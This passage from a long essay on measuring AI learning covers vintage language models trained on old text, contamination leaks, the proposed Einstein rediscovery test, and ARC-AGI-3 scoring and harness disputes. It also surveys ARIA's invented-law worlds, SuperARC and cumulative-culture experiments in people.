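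Every correct program from a vintage model was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. The most impressive one decoded a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt contained the encoding program, and Talkie copied it and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

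The result might show generalisation, but chance is also a serious possibility. The encoding program uses four arithmetic operators. If a model copied it and randomly replaced one of them with another of the five common operators, there would be 16 possible results, one of them correct. In 100 attempts, such a model would have a more than 99% chance of finding the correct one at least once. The researchers could distinguish between these explanations by counting how often Talkie changed the right operator and how often it changed a wrong one. Reversing a cipher wasn't a new idea in 1930 either, since people had used ciphers of this kind since Roman times, although the notation was new.

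The web-trained models aren't a perfect comparison, because their training text contained a lot of code and was also much cleaner. Another twin, trained on modern text without any programming, would show how much of the gap comes from the lack of code. But it would be difficult to remove every trace of programming from web text.

The steady improvement is probably the most interesting result, because it raises the question of what a much larger vintage model could do. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training one at about the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to match the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed the 13-billion-parameter Talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, so the larger model's performance on Python is still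 unknown.

### How later knowledge gets in

Talkie is not free of contamination, although Levine and colleagues call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". When someone asked it who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed some of his laws. It also gave information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

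Old documents can contain newer text. A library may date a book correctly but scan a modern introduction along with it. Another vintage model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM to journals and other series whose catalogue entries gave only the year the series began. Later volumes therefore passed the filter, and a model with a 1913 cutoff learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964.

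Transcribing the text can create leaks too. Older scanning software turns printed pages into text full of mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on its output learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

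To measure leaks, Luo and colleagues asked vintage models about 1,744 historical events. A modern model judged whether each answer gave the right year and showed real knowledge of the event. Talkie passed on 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and on none of the 1,025 after it. When the judge ignored the year, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

These leakage rates are low, but the test can easily miss leaks. Talkie failed on about two thirds of the events that it could legitimately have read about, so failing on a later event is weak evidence that the event wasn't in its training data. Talkie also got a strict score of zero even though it knew that Roosevelt became president in 1933. It wrongly said that his presidency ended in 1937, when he was in office until 1945. A model can evidently learn something from a leak without remembering it well enough to pass.

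Another check measures surprise, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the words in a description of an event. Surprise rises around the cutoff for vintage models but stays roughly flat across the centuries for a modern Llama model. This shows that the cutoff has an effect on average, but it can't rule out that a few later documents leaked into the training data.

How much a leak matters depends on the task. Knowing about the United Nations doesn't help a model write Python, but one popular article about Einstein could ruin a test that asks for the theory of relativity. So it makes sense to search the training text for the particular answer as well as for later facts in general.

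The later stages of training can also introduce modern knowledge. After its main training, a model can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on sample conversations. Levine and colleagues began with material from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate Talkie's answers and trained on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this gives the model some modern habits, and say that an earlier version answered in listicles after this process.

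Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, in which every word in their sample answers, apart from a short list of common grammatical words, had to come from the historical passage on which the answer was based. However, Claude wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then checked for modern knowledge. The resulting models followed instructions about as well as GPT-1900, whose developer had tuned it on answers written freely by modern models. The strict method therefore seems practical, at least for small models.

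### The Einstein test

In The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, Demis Hassabis proposes testing for AGI by training a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He says a system that can do this is AGI.

The choice of 1911 matters because a model with a complete library from that year would start from where Einstein had got to after several years' work. He published special relativity in 1905. By 1907 he had published the idea that someone in a closed, accelerating box would feel just as if gravity were pulling them down. In 1911 he used this idea to predict that the sun's gravity bends starlight, although he predicted only half the correct amount. The model would also need to read German, because Einstein published these papers in German journals, and Talkie's text is almost all English.

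Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models lack the ability to invent new explanations (abduction), which Einstein needed to develop general relativity. He thinks they are good at finding patterns in data (induction) and rapidly getting better at working out what follows from given assumptions (deduction). According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. To him, the hard part was coming up with those assumptions, which Einstein did by imagining what a falling person would feel.

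If Zahavy is right, a cutoff of 1911 makes the test too easy, because Einstein had already published the central assumption by then. With a cutoff of 1906, the model would have to come up with that assumption itself.

Zahavy also argues that the data of the time gave little reason to replace Newton's theory of gravity. The main known discrepancy was a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet called Vulcan. He thinks a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would also have added a planet. His argument leaves out a theoretical conflict. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, but special relativity doesn't allow any influence to travel faster than light. A model could find this conflict by comparing textbooks, and the test would show whether it would then rethink space and time.

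Michael Hla made an early attempt at this kind of test with GPT-1900, whose training text stops before relativity and quantum theory. Its results are hard to interpret. In the test by Luo and colleagues, it correctly recalled and dated only 5.6% of events from before its cutoff, so a failure at physics would not be surprising. A success would also be suspect, because the modern models that wrote its sample answers were trained on text about relativity.

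### What would count as a rediscovery?

A more formal version of the Einstein test tries to prevent developers from preparing for the answer by having them submit their system's design and training procedure first. An expert committee then picks a breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that existed before it for the system to train on. During the test, human assistants supply the results of any experiment that would have been possible at the time. The system continues until it claims success or gives up.

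The prompt is the hardest part to get right. Asking the system why the speed of light is the same for every observer gives it the question, and choosing that question was a large part of Einstein's achievement. The physicist Suvrat Raju told Sky News Arabia that current models lack "scientific taste", the ability to pick a question worth investigating. A prompt that supplies the question does not test this ability. A vaguer prompt, such as a request to improve physics, could produce almost anything. A reasonable compromise is to give the system a list of the problems that physicists of the time discussed in print, including those that led nowhere.

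The assistants could also give hints without meaning to, as the people who questioned the horse Clever Hans did. An assistant who knows the answer may respond more helpfully to a promising request. Using assistants who don't know which breakthrough the committee picked would be safer, although a physicist would soon work it out.

Hindsight also makes the answer hard to mark. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for signs that the Earth moves through the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, and found none. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* explains, many physicists kept believing in the ether anyway. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through it become shorter, which would hide signs of this motion. By 1904 he had equations of the same form as those Einstein used a year later, but he still believed in the ether. If a model with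 a 1904 cutoff repeated Lorentz's equations, a marker who checked only the mathematics might give it credit for special relativity. But if the marker insisted on Einstein's explanation, they might reject a different theory that was just as good.

The number of attempts matters here as much as it did in the Python experiment. If a model writes a thousand speculative essays about gravity, one of them may well contain a sentence about curved space, and a reader who knows the answer will notice it. A physicist in 1911 could not have picked out that essay. The model should therefore choose its own best answer before anyone marks it.

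A single discovery is also a very small sample. For one trial, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of 136 percentage points, which rules out no success rate, and even 20 randomly chosen discoveries would leave a margin of 30 points. General relativity is also not a random choice. It is famous partly because it was unusual, and a tester who picks it already knows that one person could solve the problem by thinking. Patents would be a better source. Levine and colleagues suggest testing vintage models on later inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier. A tester could draw from the thousands of less famous patents granted after the cutoff, and include problems that nobody solved for decades.

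Failing the Einstein test would show little about an AI system's generality, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it too. Passing would be impressive, but it would be evidence about only one field. Learning Python is a closer match to cross-generational participation, because ordinary people can do it.

### Is there enough old text?

TypewriterLM's training text contains 54 billion tokens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion. Only 70 million of the 54 billion come from the collection's one dedicated source of scientific papers, although many of the books are about science. People can scan more old text, but the total amount that exists is fixed.

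If a vintage model fails, it may therefore have had too little text to learn from. That is a fair reason not to blame the architecture, but a weaker reason to reject the test. Someone who read for eight hours a day for twenty years, at 300 words a minute, would read about a billion words. TypewriterLM's text is roughly forty times as long. Einstein needed far less, although he also learned from seeing and handling things and from talking to colleagues. If current training methods need trillions of words to reach a level that people reach with a billion, the failure is still evidence about how well those methods generalise.

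### Months of training, days of testing

Testing a vintage model takes no longer than testing any other. A computer can mark the short Python problems immediately, but open-ended physics takes longer. Sky News Arabia describes an experiment in which ChatGPT and Claude together drafted a physics paper within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it.

Training is slower, mostly because the text has to be prepared. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes about three months of daily work on a model with 340 million parameters, with most of that time spent preparing the text. The project cost about $80.

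Larger models also need more computing time. In *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, Vergnes (2026) trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65 billion tokens of modern text in 43 hours, using eight graphics processors. Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model the size of Talkie would need about 13 times as much computation. This would take around 24 days on the same machines and cost about $13,000, not counting failed runs or the preparation of the text.

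After that, testers can use the same model for as many short tests as they like. Unless someone trains it further, a model with a 1930 cutoff will never have read about Python, even if people publish the test questions. The next architecture will need its own training run, but it can use the same cleaned text.

The results apply to a model's design and training method, and only indirectly to commercial products. Talkie's performance on Python is evidence about how far a language model of its size can get by training on old books. It can't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's score on a programming benchmark comes from memory, because Astra has already trained on modern code and nobody can undo that. Testers of finished commercial models still have to rely on secret, recent or altered questions.

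## Measuring how quickly a system learns an unfamiliar task

Secret, recent and altered questions can show that a model isn't repeating a stored answer, but not whether it can learn, because it may solve a new physics problem entirely with physics it already knew. In 2019 Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence based on learning, in which a system is more intelligent if it gains more skill at new tasks from the same amount of prior knowledge and experience.

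### Chollet's formula

In simplified form, the formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

The terms have these meanings:

- Skill is how well the system performs the task after practising.
- Difficulty is how much of the solution the practice leaves out. If a method that works in practice also works unchanged in the test, the difficulty is zero.
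- Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before it started.
- Experience is the new and relevant information that it takes in while practising.

The tester chooses which tasks to include. The full version also gives some tasks more weight than others and averages over the different ways a system could practise.

Suppose two systems both master a new game with a difficulty of 0.8, so each has a skill of 1. System A starts with 0.1 of the solution and takes in another 0.4 by playing, so its score is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. System B starts with 0.7 of the solution and takes in 0.1, so its score is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. B scores lower because it already had most of the solution, although anyone watching would think it learned faster, since it needed much less practice.

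Of Chollet's four terms, only skill is easy to measure. He defines the other three (priors, experience and difficulty) using the length of the shortest program that solves the task, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can compute that length. Testers can estimate experience by counting examples or moves, and they can judge difficulty roughly by comparing the programs that solve different tasks. But nobody can measure the priors of a large model, because they would have to work out how much a trillion parameters already contain about a particular game, and outsiders don't know what the model trained on.

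Chollet gets around this by using tasks that need only the knowledge people have from birth or soon after, such as the knowledge that objects don't suddenly vanish. A person and a machine then start with roughly the same useful knowledge, as long as the developer hasn't trained the machine on similar tasks.

### From coloured grids to games

ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet published along with the formula, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, if the rule is that objects fall, a red square and a blue bar near the top of the first grid will be on the bottom row of the second. The solver then receives a new first grid and has to draw the second, cell by cell. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to ARC Prize's launch paper for the latest version, *ARC-AGI-3*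 (2026).

The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-1 scored about 20% in 2020 and 53.5% in 2024. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles from 2025. People take about five minutes to solve each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

A system doesn't have to be general to do well on the original puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles with two attempts at each, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. It scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

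A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. If every object in the examples starts four rows above the bottom, "move everything down four rows" fits them as well as "drop everything to the bottom". A second test grid with objects at other heights would distinguish the two rules. Mitchell's group found that reasoning models stated the intended rule less often than people did, even when their grids were correct.

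ARC Prize suspects that developers have also trained models on puzzles of this kind. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on ARC-AGI-2, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC puzzles use, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such puzzles, most test puzzles will resemble something the model has practised.

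In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has a few controls, which can include five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container and another pours paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an attempt in which Opus 4.7 identified what both keys did within six moves but never worked out that it had to line up the container before dipping it. GPT-5.5 went wrong in another game, ls20, because it misidentified the game as the arcade game Breakout.

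Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. This gives some protection against a player succeeding with a wrong rule, because one that happens to work on level 2 will often fail on level 5. The designers also avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

To check that two games were different enough, the designers compared the programs that solve them. If each game needs a 300-line program, but a single 300-line program can solve both, the games are too similar. This is a rough, practical substitute for the difficulty term in Chollet's formula. The designers also tested the games with random players, aiming for levels that such a player would pass no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They allowed better odds on introductory levels, such as the first level of ls20,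 which a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of passing.

ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games and withheld the rest. It tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it has to send to the developers' computers, and uses another 55 for its competition. Scores on the public games mean little, because ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human players' moves.

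### Counting moves

The score for a level depends on how many actions the AI system used compared with a person playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the person needed 10 actions and the system needed 14, the score is (10/14)², or 0.51. If the system needed 100, the formula would give 0.01. Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Only moves in the game count, so the time a system spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so in practice the lowest possible score for a completed level is 0.04.

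At launch the maximum level score was 1, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize raised it to 1.15 in a revision the following month, so that a fast level could make up for a slightly slow one. (The equation in the revised paper would allow 1.32, but *Schema* (2026) gives a version that matches the paper's description.) A cap is needed because, without one, a system that found a trick for finishing a 20-action level in 2 actions would score 100 on that level.

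Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. A system that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck has completed half the levels but scores only 6/21, or 29%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so the system can't raise that 29% by playing those three levels more efficiently.

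The score depends just as much on the choice of human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game. The March rules set the baseline at the second-best player's number of actions, but the April revision uses the median among those who completed the level. If five people finish a level, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 actions, the baseline is 30 under the March rules and 40 under the April rules. A system that takes 60 actions scores 0.25 with the first baseline and 0.44 with the second. The five people who didn't finish don't affect either baseline.

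When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people finished each one, not that an ordinary person would score 100%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably score above 90%, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the scoring rules make it believable. Unfinished levels score zero, and even someone who finishes everything loses points for inconsistency. A player who takes half the baseline number of actions on one level and twice the baseline on another scores 1.15 and 0.25, which average 0.70 if the levels have equal weight.

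### From 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months

These are scores on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's own minimal set-up, in order of the models' release:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch under the revised scoring, and Opus 5 set its record in July. Astra followed in September with 62.7%, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported these results at the end of October. If the estimate of 48% for people is about right, Astra probably beat the average person even with 62.7%, because the semi-private games are harder than the public ones.

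*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize's report on the previous year's competition, treats the number of actions as a measure of learning efficiency. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even after they could finish the games. But Astra, run in the Provider Adapter harness at maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks that leading models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

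Although Astra was efficient in other ways, it cost much more per game than a human tester. Averaged over 55 games, its best runs cost about $475 per game in the Standard harness and about $340 in the adapter. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

Programs built for the competition face much tighter limits, and must run within nine hours on a single graphics processor without internet access. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports an official score of 16.53 under these conditions, and argues that the main difficulty is perceiving the grid rather than planning the moves. That score is far above those of the best general models in March. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones, although no specialised program is known to have come close to Astra under the competition's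 rules. ARC Prize is due to announce the winners on 4 December 2026.

### What may a model remember between moves?

At launch, ARC Prize told every model in the same short prompt that it was playing a game and should try to win. ARC Prize allowed no extra software for strategy or memory, because it wanted to measure the model rather than the skill of the programmers who wrote the software.

An experiment with a hand-built harness supported this decision. Researchers at Duke University wrote software that let a model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. They developed it with three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the full public set. On a version of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% either way.

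ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses work on games their designers have seen and don't transfer to others. The Decoder described the 97.1% as a score on a known environment. But TR87 is not among the three games that the paper names as the harness's targets. If it was new to the Duke researchers, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, so there is less reason to dismiss it. Opus 4.6 could clearly read the grids and use the controls, since it scored 97.1% with the harness, so the format didn't cause its zero without the harness.

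In July OpenAI objected that the official harness was unfair to its models. OpenAI trains them to reason privately before each reply, and its products keep that reasoning for later. The harness deleted it after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. That limit leaves room for about 42 grids at one character per cell.

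OpenAI ran the public games again with two changes: the model kept its reasoning, and the software summarised the record when it grew too long (OpenAI calls this compaction). The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output text. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games, so The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* is wrong to compare that score with the 38.3%.

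Chollet replied that harnesses containing knowledge about the benchmark are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Chollet's distinction seems right, because a person who forgot each plan after every move would also be bad at new games, and a record of the model's own thoughts gives it no information about the game that it hadn't already worked out.

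Astra's results fit OpenAI's explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" but 17.5% with it set to "low". Perhaps it wrote more of its working in the visible notes when it couldn't reason in private, and the harness kept those notes. In the adapter, which preserves private reasoning, the effort setting made almost no difference to the score.

No harness is completely neutral. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that a designer can present the grid as a picture, a table of symbols, a summary of objects or a list of changes since the last move, and that ARC-AGI-3 doesn't specify which. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a more elaborate harness that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against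 what happened. ARC Prize treats results from this harness as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no such tools.

The 99.9% is therefore a fair measure of how well Astra learns these games when it can remember its own reasoning. ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it still doesn't call this result AGI, partly because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human. A successful human attempt at one of these games typically took about eight minutes, so even a perfect score is little evidence of how well a system learns skills that take people months.

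### Faster learning or more practice?

A system may need few moves because it learned quickly from them or because it started with most of the solution, as with systems A and B above. The score counts only experience in the game, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

The dispute began with Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. The model's score jumped to 30.2%, which ARC Prize attributed to better logical reasoning. Opus 5 had translated games into algebra and written its own equations for reflections, which the testers hadn't observed in earlier models. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that the company could also have trained the model on similar puzzles, with examples of useful moves, mistakes and recoveries.

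Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games he maintains, which developers have had less reason to train for than ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 43.4, roughly level with Kimi K3 and Anthropic's own Fable 5, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a single move, so it must have recognised the type of game rather than learned the rules by playing. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games of that genre.

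Greg Kamradt, who helped create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad result could be an isolated failure. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, despite scoring far lower overall. Kamradt added that a game with common mechanics may not test novelty. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had made broader gains, but much smaller ones than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested.

Opus 5 improved on games that Anthropic couldn't have copied, so some of its progress carries over to other games. But the difference between the two benchmarks is a good reason to think that its jump on ARC-AGI-3 exaggerates how much better it had become at learning in general. The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out more than five months after the format became public. ARC Prize deliberately made the semi-private games different from the public ones, which rules out simple copying but not practice on thousands of invented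 games with similar controls.

Ning's comparison with programming suggests that training on games may still lead to something useful. Models first mastered simple coding benchmarks such as HumanEval, then did well in competitions with new problems, and eventually became practical programming assistants. If developers train on a wide enough range of games, new games will increasingly resemble something the model has practised. Whether that counts as learning won't matter for many purposes, but it does matter for a claim about tasks nobody has thought of yet, because a developer can't generate practice material for those.

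Repeating Ning's comparison for each new model is probably the most informative check. If a model improves as much on several private benchmarks with unfamiliar rules as it does on a famous one, targeted training is unlikely to explain the improvement. If its score on the famous benchmark rises much faster, targeted training probably explains at least part of the rise.

### Worlds with invented laws

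Another way to limit the value of prior knowledge is to make that knowledge wrong. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, in which experiments give results that would be completely atypical on Earth. Each world has around five hidden rules. A model that recites real chemistry in the chemistry world will get the rules wrong. It can still use its knowledge of experimental design, so the worlds remove only part of the advantage of prior knowledge.

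ARIA built a system called Albert to run the experiments. Albert uses a language model in several roles. An explorer tries the three to six instruments in each world. A theorist then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a director chooses one to test, and a technician carries it out. A chronicler summarises the records when they become too long. The cycle repeats until the director decides the theory is complete, or until 24 hours have passed.

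Each model had three runs in each world, and ARIA kept only the best. Gemini and GPT models then voted on how many of the hidden rules the submitted theory contained, and people checked many of these judgements. The final score is the share of all the rules that the model found in its best runs.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world and all but one in the causal world. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, where no model found some of the rules. If each world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 scored at most 18 out of 25, or 0.72, and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16 out of 25, or 0.64. ARIA reports a significant improvement over the six months before June, and GPT-6 Astra came out later, so current models may do better than these figures.

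The scoring is generous. Keeping the best of three runs raises the result, since a model with a 30% chance of solving a world completely in one run has a 66% chance of doing so in at least one of three. ARIA also doesn't subtract points for wrong rules, so a model could gain by submitting many guesses without understanding the world. Asking the model to predict the results of experiments it hadn't run would be stricter, because false rules would then lower its score.

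In a second benchmark, Alloy, Albert mixes 40 base compounds, which interact in unexpected ways, to make a material with the highest possible quality. It doesn't have to discover any laws. The score combines the material's quality, out of 100, with a penalty for each experiment. Like the count of moves in ARC-AGI-3, the penalty favours systems that need little experience. ARIA tested two OpenAI models and two Gemini models, running each configuration 50 times to examine how much the results varied.

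In the simplest configuration, the model used the instruments directly. In others it could write its own code, keep a memory of good strategies (but not exact answers) from earlier runs, or do both. ARIA had expected more from these additions, which brought little automatic benefit. Code sometimes produced a useful search program, but at other times the model spent most of the run debugging it. In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, better memory raised scores enormously. The two results are compatible because the ARC-AGI-3 settings stopped a model from losing its own reasoning within a game, while Albert's memory carried advice from one run to the next.

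Five worlds are a small sample. ARIA keeps their rules secret to keep them out of training data. It also raises the concern that help from language models may have made the worlds easier for language models. A model that helps invent the laws may choose the kind that another model would guess. One precaution is to have people write some of the worlds without a model's help, then compare scores on those worlds with scores on the rest.

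### Learning a whole video game

The games in ARC-AGI-3 take minutes, but people spend days getting good at a commercial video game. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a proposal by Julian Togelius and colleagues to test whether an AI system can learn such a game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. The system would not have seen the game before and could not practise on millions of simulated copies.

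This proposal responds to a long series of narrow successes. Programs that learn by trial and error can beat champions, but they may need billions of practice games, and some fail if a tester changes the colours or moves objects on the screen. Programs that plan ahead, as in chess, can play more kinds of game but need a fast and accurate simulation, which isn't available for most modern video games. Togelius and colleagues argue that language models also do badly on unfamiliar games, and that their successes with famous ones depend heavily on software built for those games.

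Astra's results have made this out of date for small grid games, but not for long ones. OpenAI lists several commercial games that GPT-5.6 Sol has played well, including Pokémon FireRed, which it beat using only images of the screen. But that game is more than twenty years old and has many guides online. Slay the Spire 2 is a better example because it came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The researcher Ethan Mollick showed GPT-5.6 Sol beating one of the game's randomised daily challenges. However, the model could have read a lot about the original Slay the Spire, and a single success doesn't show how often the model would win.

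A tester could measure this with a learning curve. The system and several people would play a game none of them had seen before for, say, 30 hours, and the tester would record each player's performance after every hour. A system that starts well but stops improving probably relied on what it already knew, while one that starts badly and catches up with the people has learned during the test. ARC-AGI-3 provides some of this information, because a player has to reuse earlier discoveries on later levels, but a game lasting minutes can't show whether a system would still be improving after a week.

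Making the games is the expensive part. ARC Prize set up its own studio, tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, and kept about a third of them. Games that take tens of hours to play would cost far more to design and to test on people. A cheaper option is to use a commercial game in the week of its release, as long as the harness blocks the guides that players start posting online almost immediately.

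### A test without human baselines

Comparing machines with people also requires choosing which people, and ARC Prize changed its choice within a month. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) avoids this choice by using mathematics as the standard. The test gives a model a sequence and measures how briefly the model can describe it and how well the model can predict what comes next.

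A program that stores and prints the first thousand square numbers (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) has to contain more than 5,500 digits. A program that multiplies each whole number by itself fits on one line and, unlike the first program, can also produce the next square. When a sequence follows a rule, a short description of it therefore shows that a system has found the rule. A random sequence has no description much shorter than the sequence itself.

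The ideal standard is the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence, the same quantity that makes Chollet's formula impossible to calculate. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues estimate it for short sequences by running an enormous number of tiny programs and counting how many produce each one. The estimate is:

complexity ≈ −log₂(share of the programs that produce the sequence)

If one program in 1,024 produces a sequence, the sequence's complexity is about 10 bits. If one in a million does, it is about 20 bits. For longer sequences, the researchers split them into short pieces and combine the estimates.

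In one experiment, forecasting models had to predict the last digit of sequences of zeros and ones. On sequences with a hidden rule, Lag-Llama was right about 70% of the time, while two other models barely reached 50%, the rate expected from guessing. All of them did about equally badly on random sequences, which can't be predicted. In another, general language models had to write formulas or programs that reproduced sequences of numbers. As the sequences became more complex, the models' answers became longer and less structured, and some programs just printed the sequence.

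The researchers conclude that language models are far from the mathematical ideal, that newer versions often do worse than older ones, and that further progress will require combining language models with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules. These conclusions go well beyond the evidence. The language models they name include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old. They also use their own estimation method as the standard for comparison. That method is symbolic, like the ones they recommend, so the test favours it over systems that work differently.

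A big advantage of SuperARC is that testers can generate new sequences indefinitely and make them as hard as they like, without hiring anyone to try them. But its researchers don't necessarily expect people to do well on such tasks. If people fail a test and still learn to fly aircraft and practise law, a model's failure on it is weak evidence that the model couldn't learn those things. Chollet argues for human baselines for a similar reason. No system can be good at every possible task, so a measure of intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and the tasks people care about are the ones they meet in life and work.

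## Compressing generations into a laboratory experiment

Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 follow one learner from the first move to the last. Cumulative culture also depends on what one learner leaves for the next, and psychologists can observe this in an afternoon. They give a few people a task and replace them one at a time. Soon nobody from the original group remains, and the newcomers have only what earlier members made, said or wrote down.

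### Planes, towers and fishing nets

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental Models for Testing Hypotheses about Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, had people either fold a sheet of paper into a plane that would fly as far as possible or build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. Ten chains of ten people did each task. A new person joined every two and a half minutes, watched for five minutes, built for five minutes and left, so there were usually two people watching and two building. They could talk to each other, and the finished planes and towers stayed on display with their measurements. A whole chain took less than half an hour.

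The first person's plane flew 2.3 metres on average, and the tenth person's flew 7.1 metres. The towers grew from 34 to 53 centimetres. The tower result is less certain because the difference between the first and tenth towers was only just statistically significant, although the upward trend across all ten positions was clear. Designs were also more alike within a chain than between chains, as expected if people were copying their predecessors.

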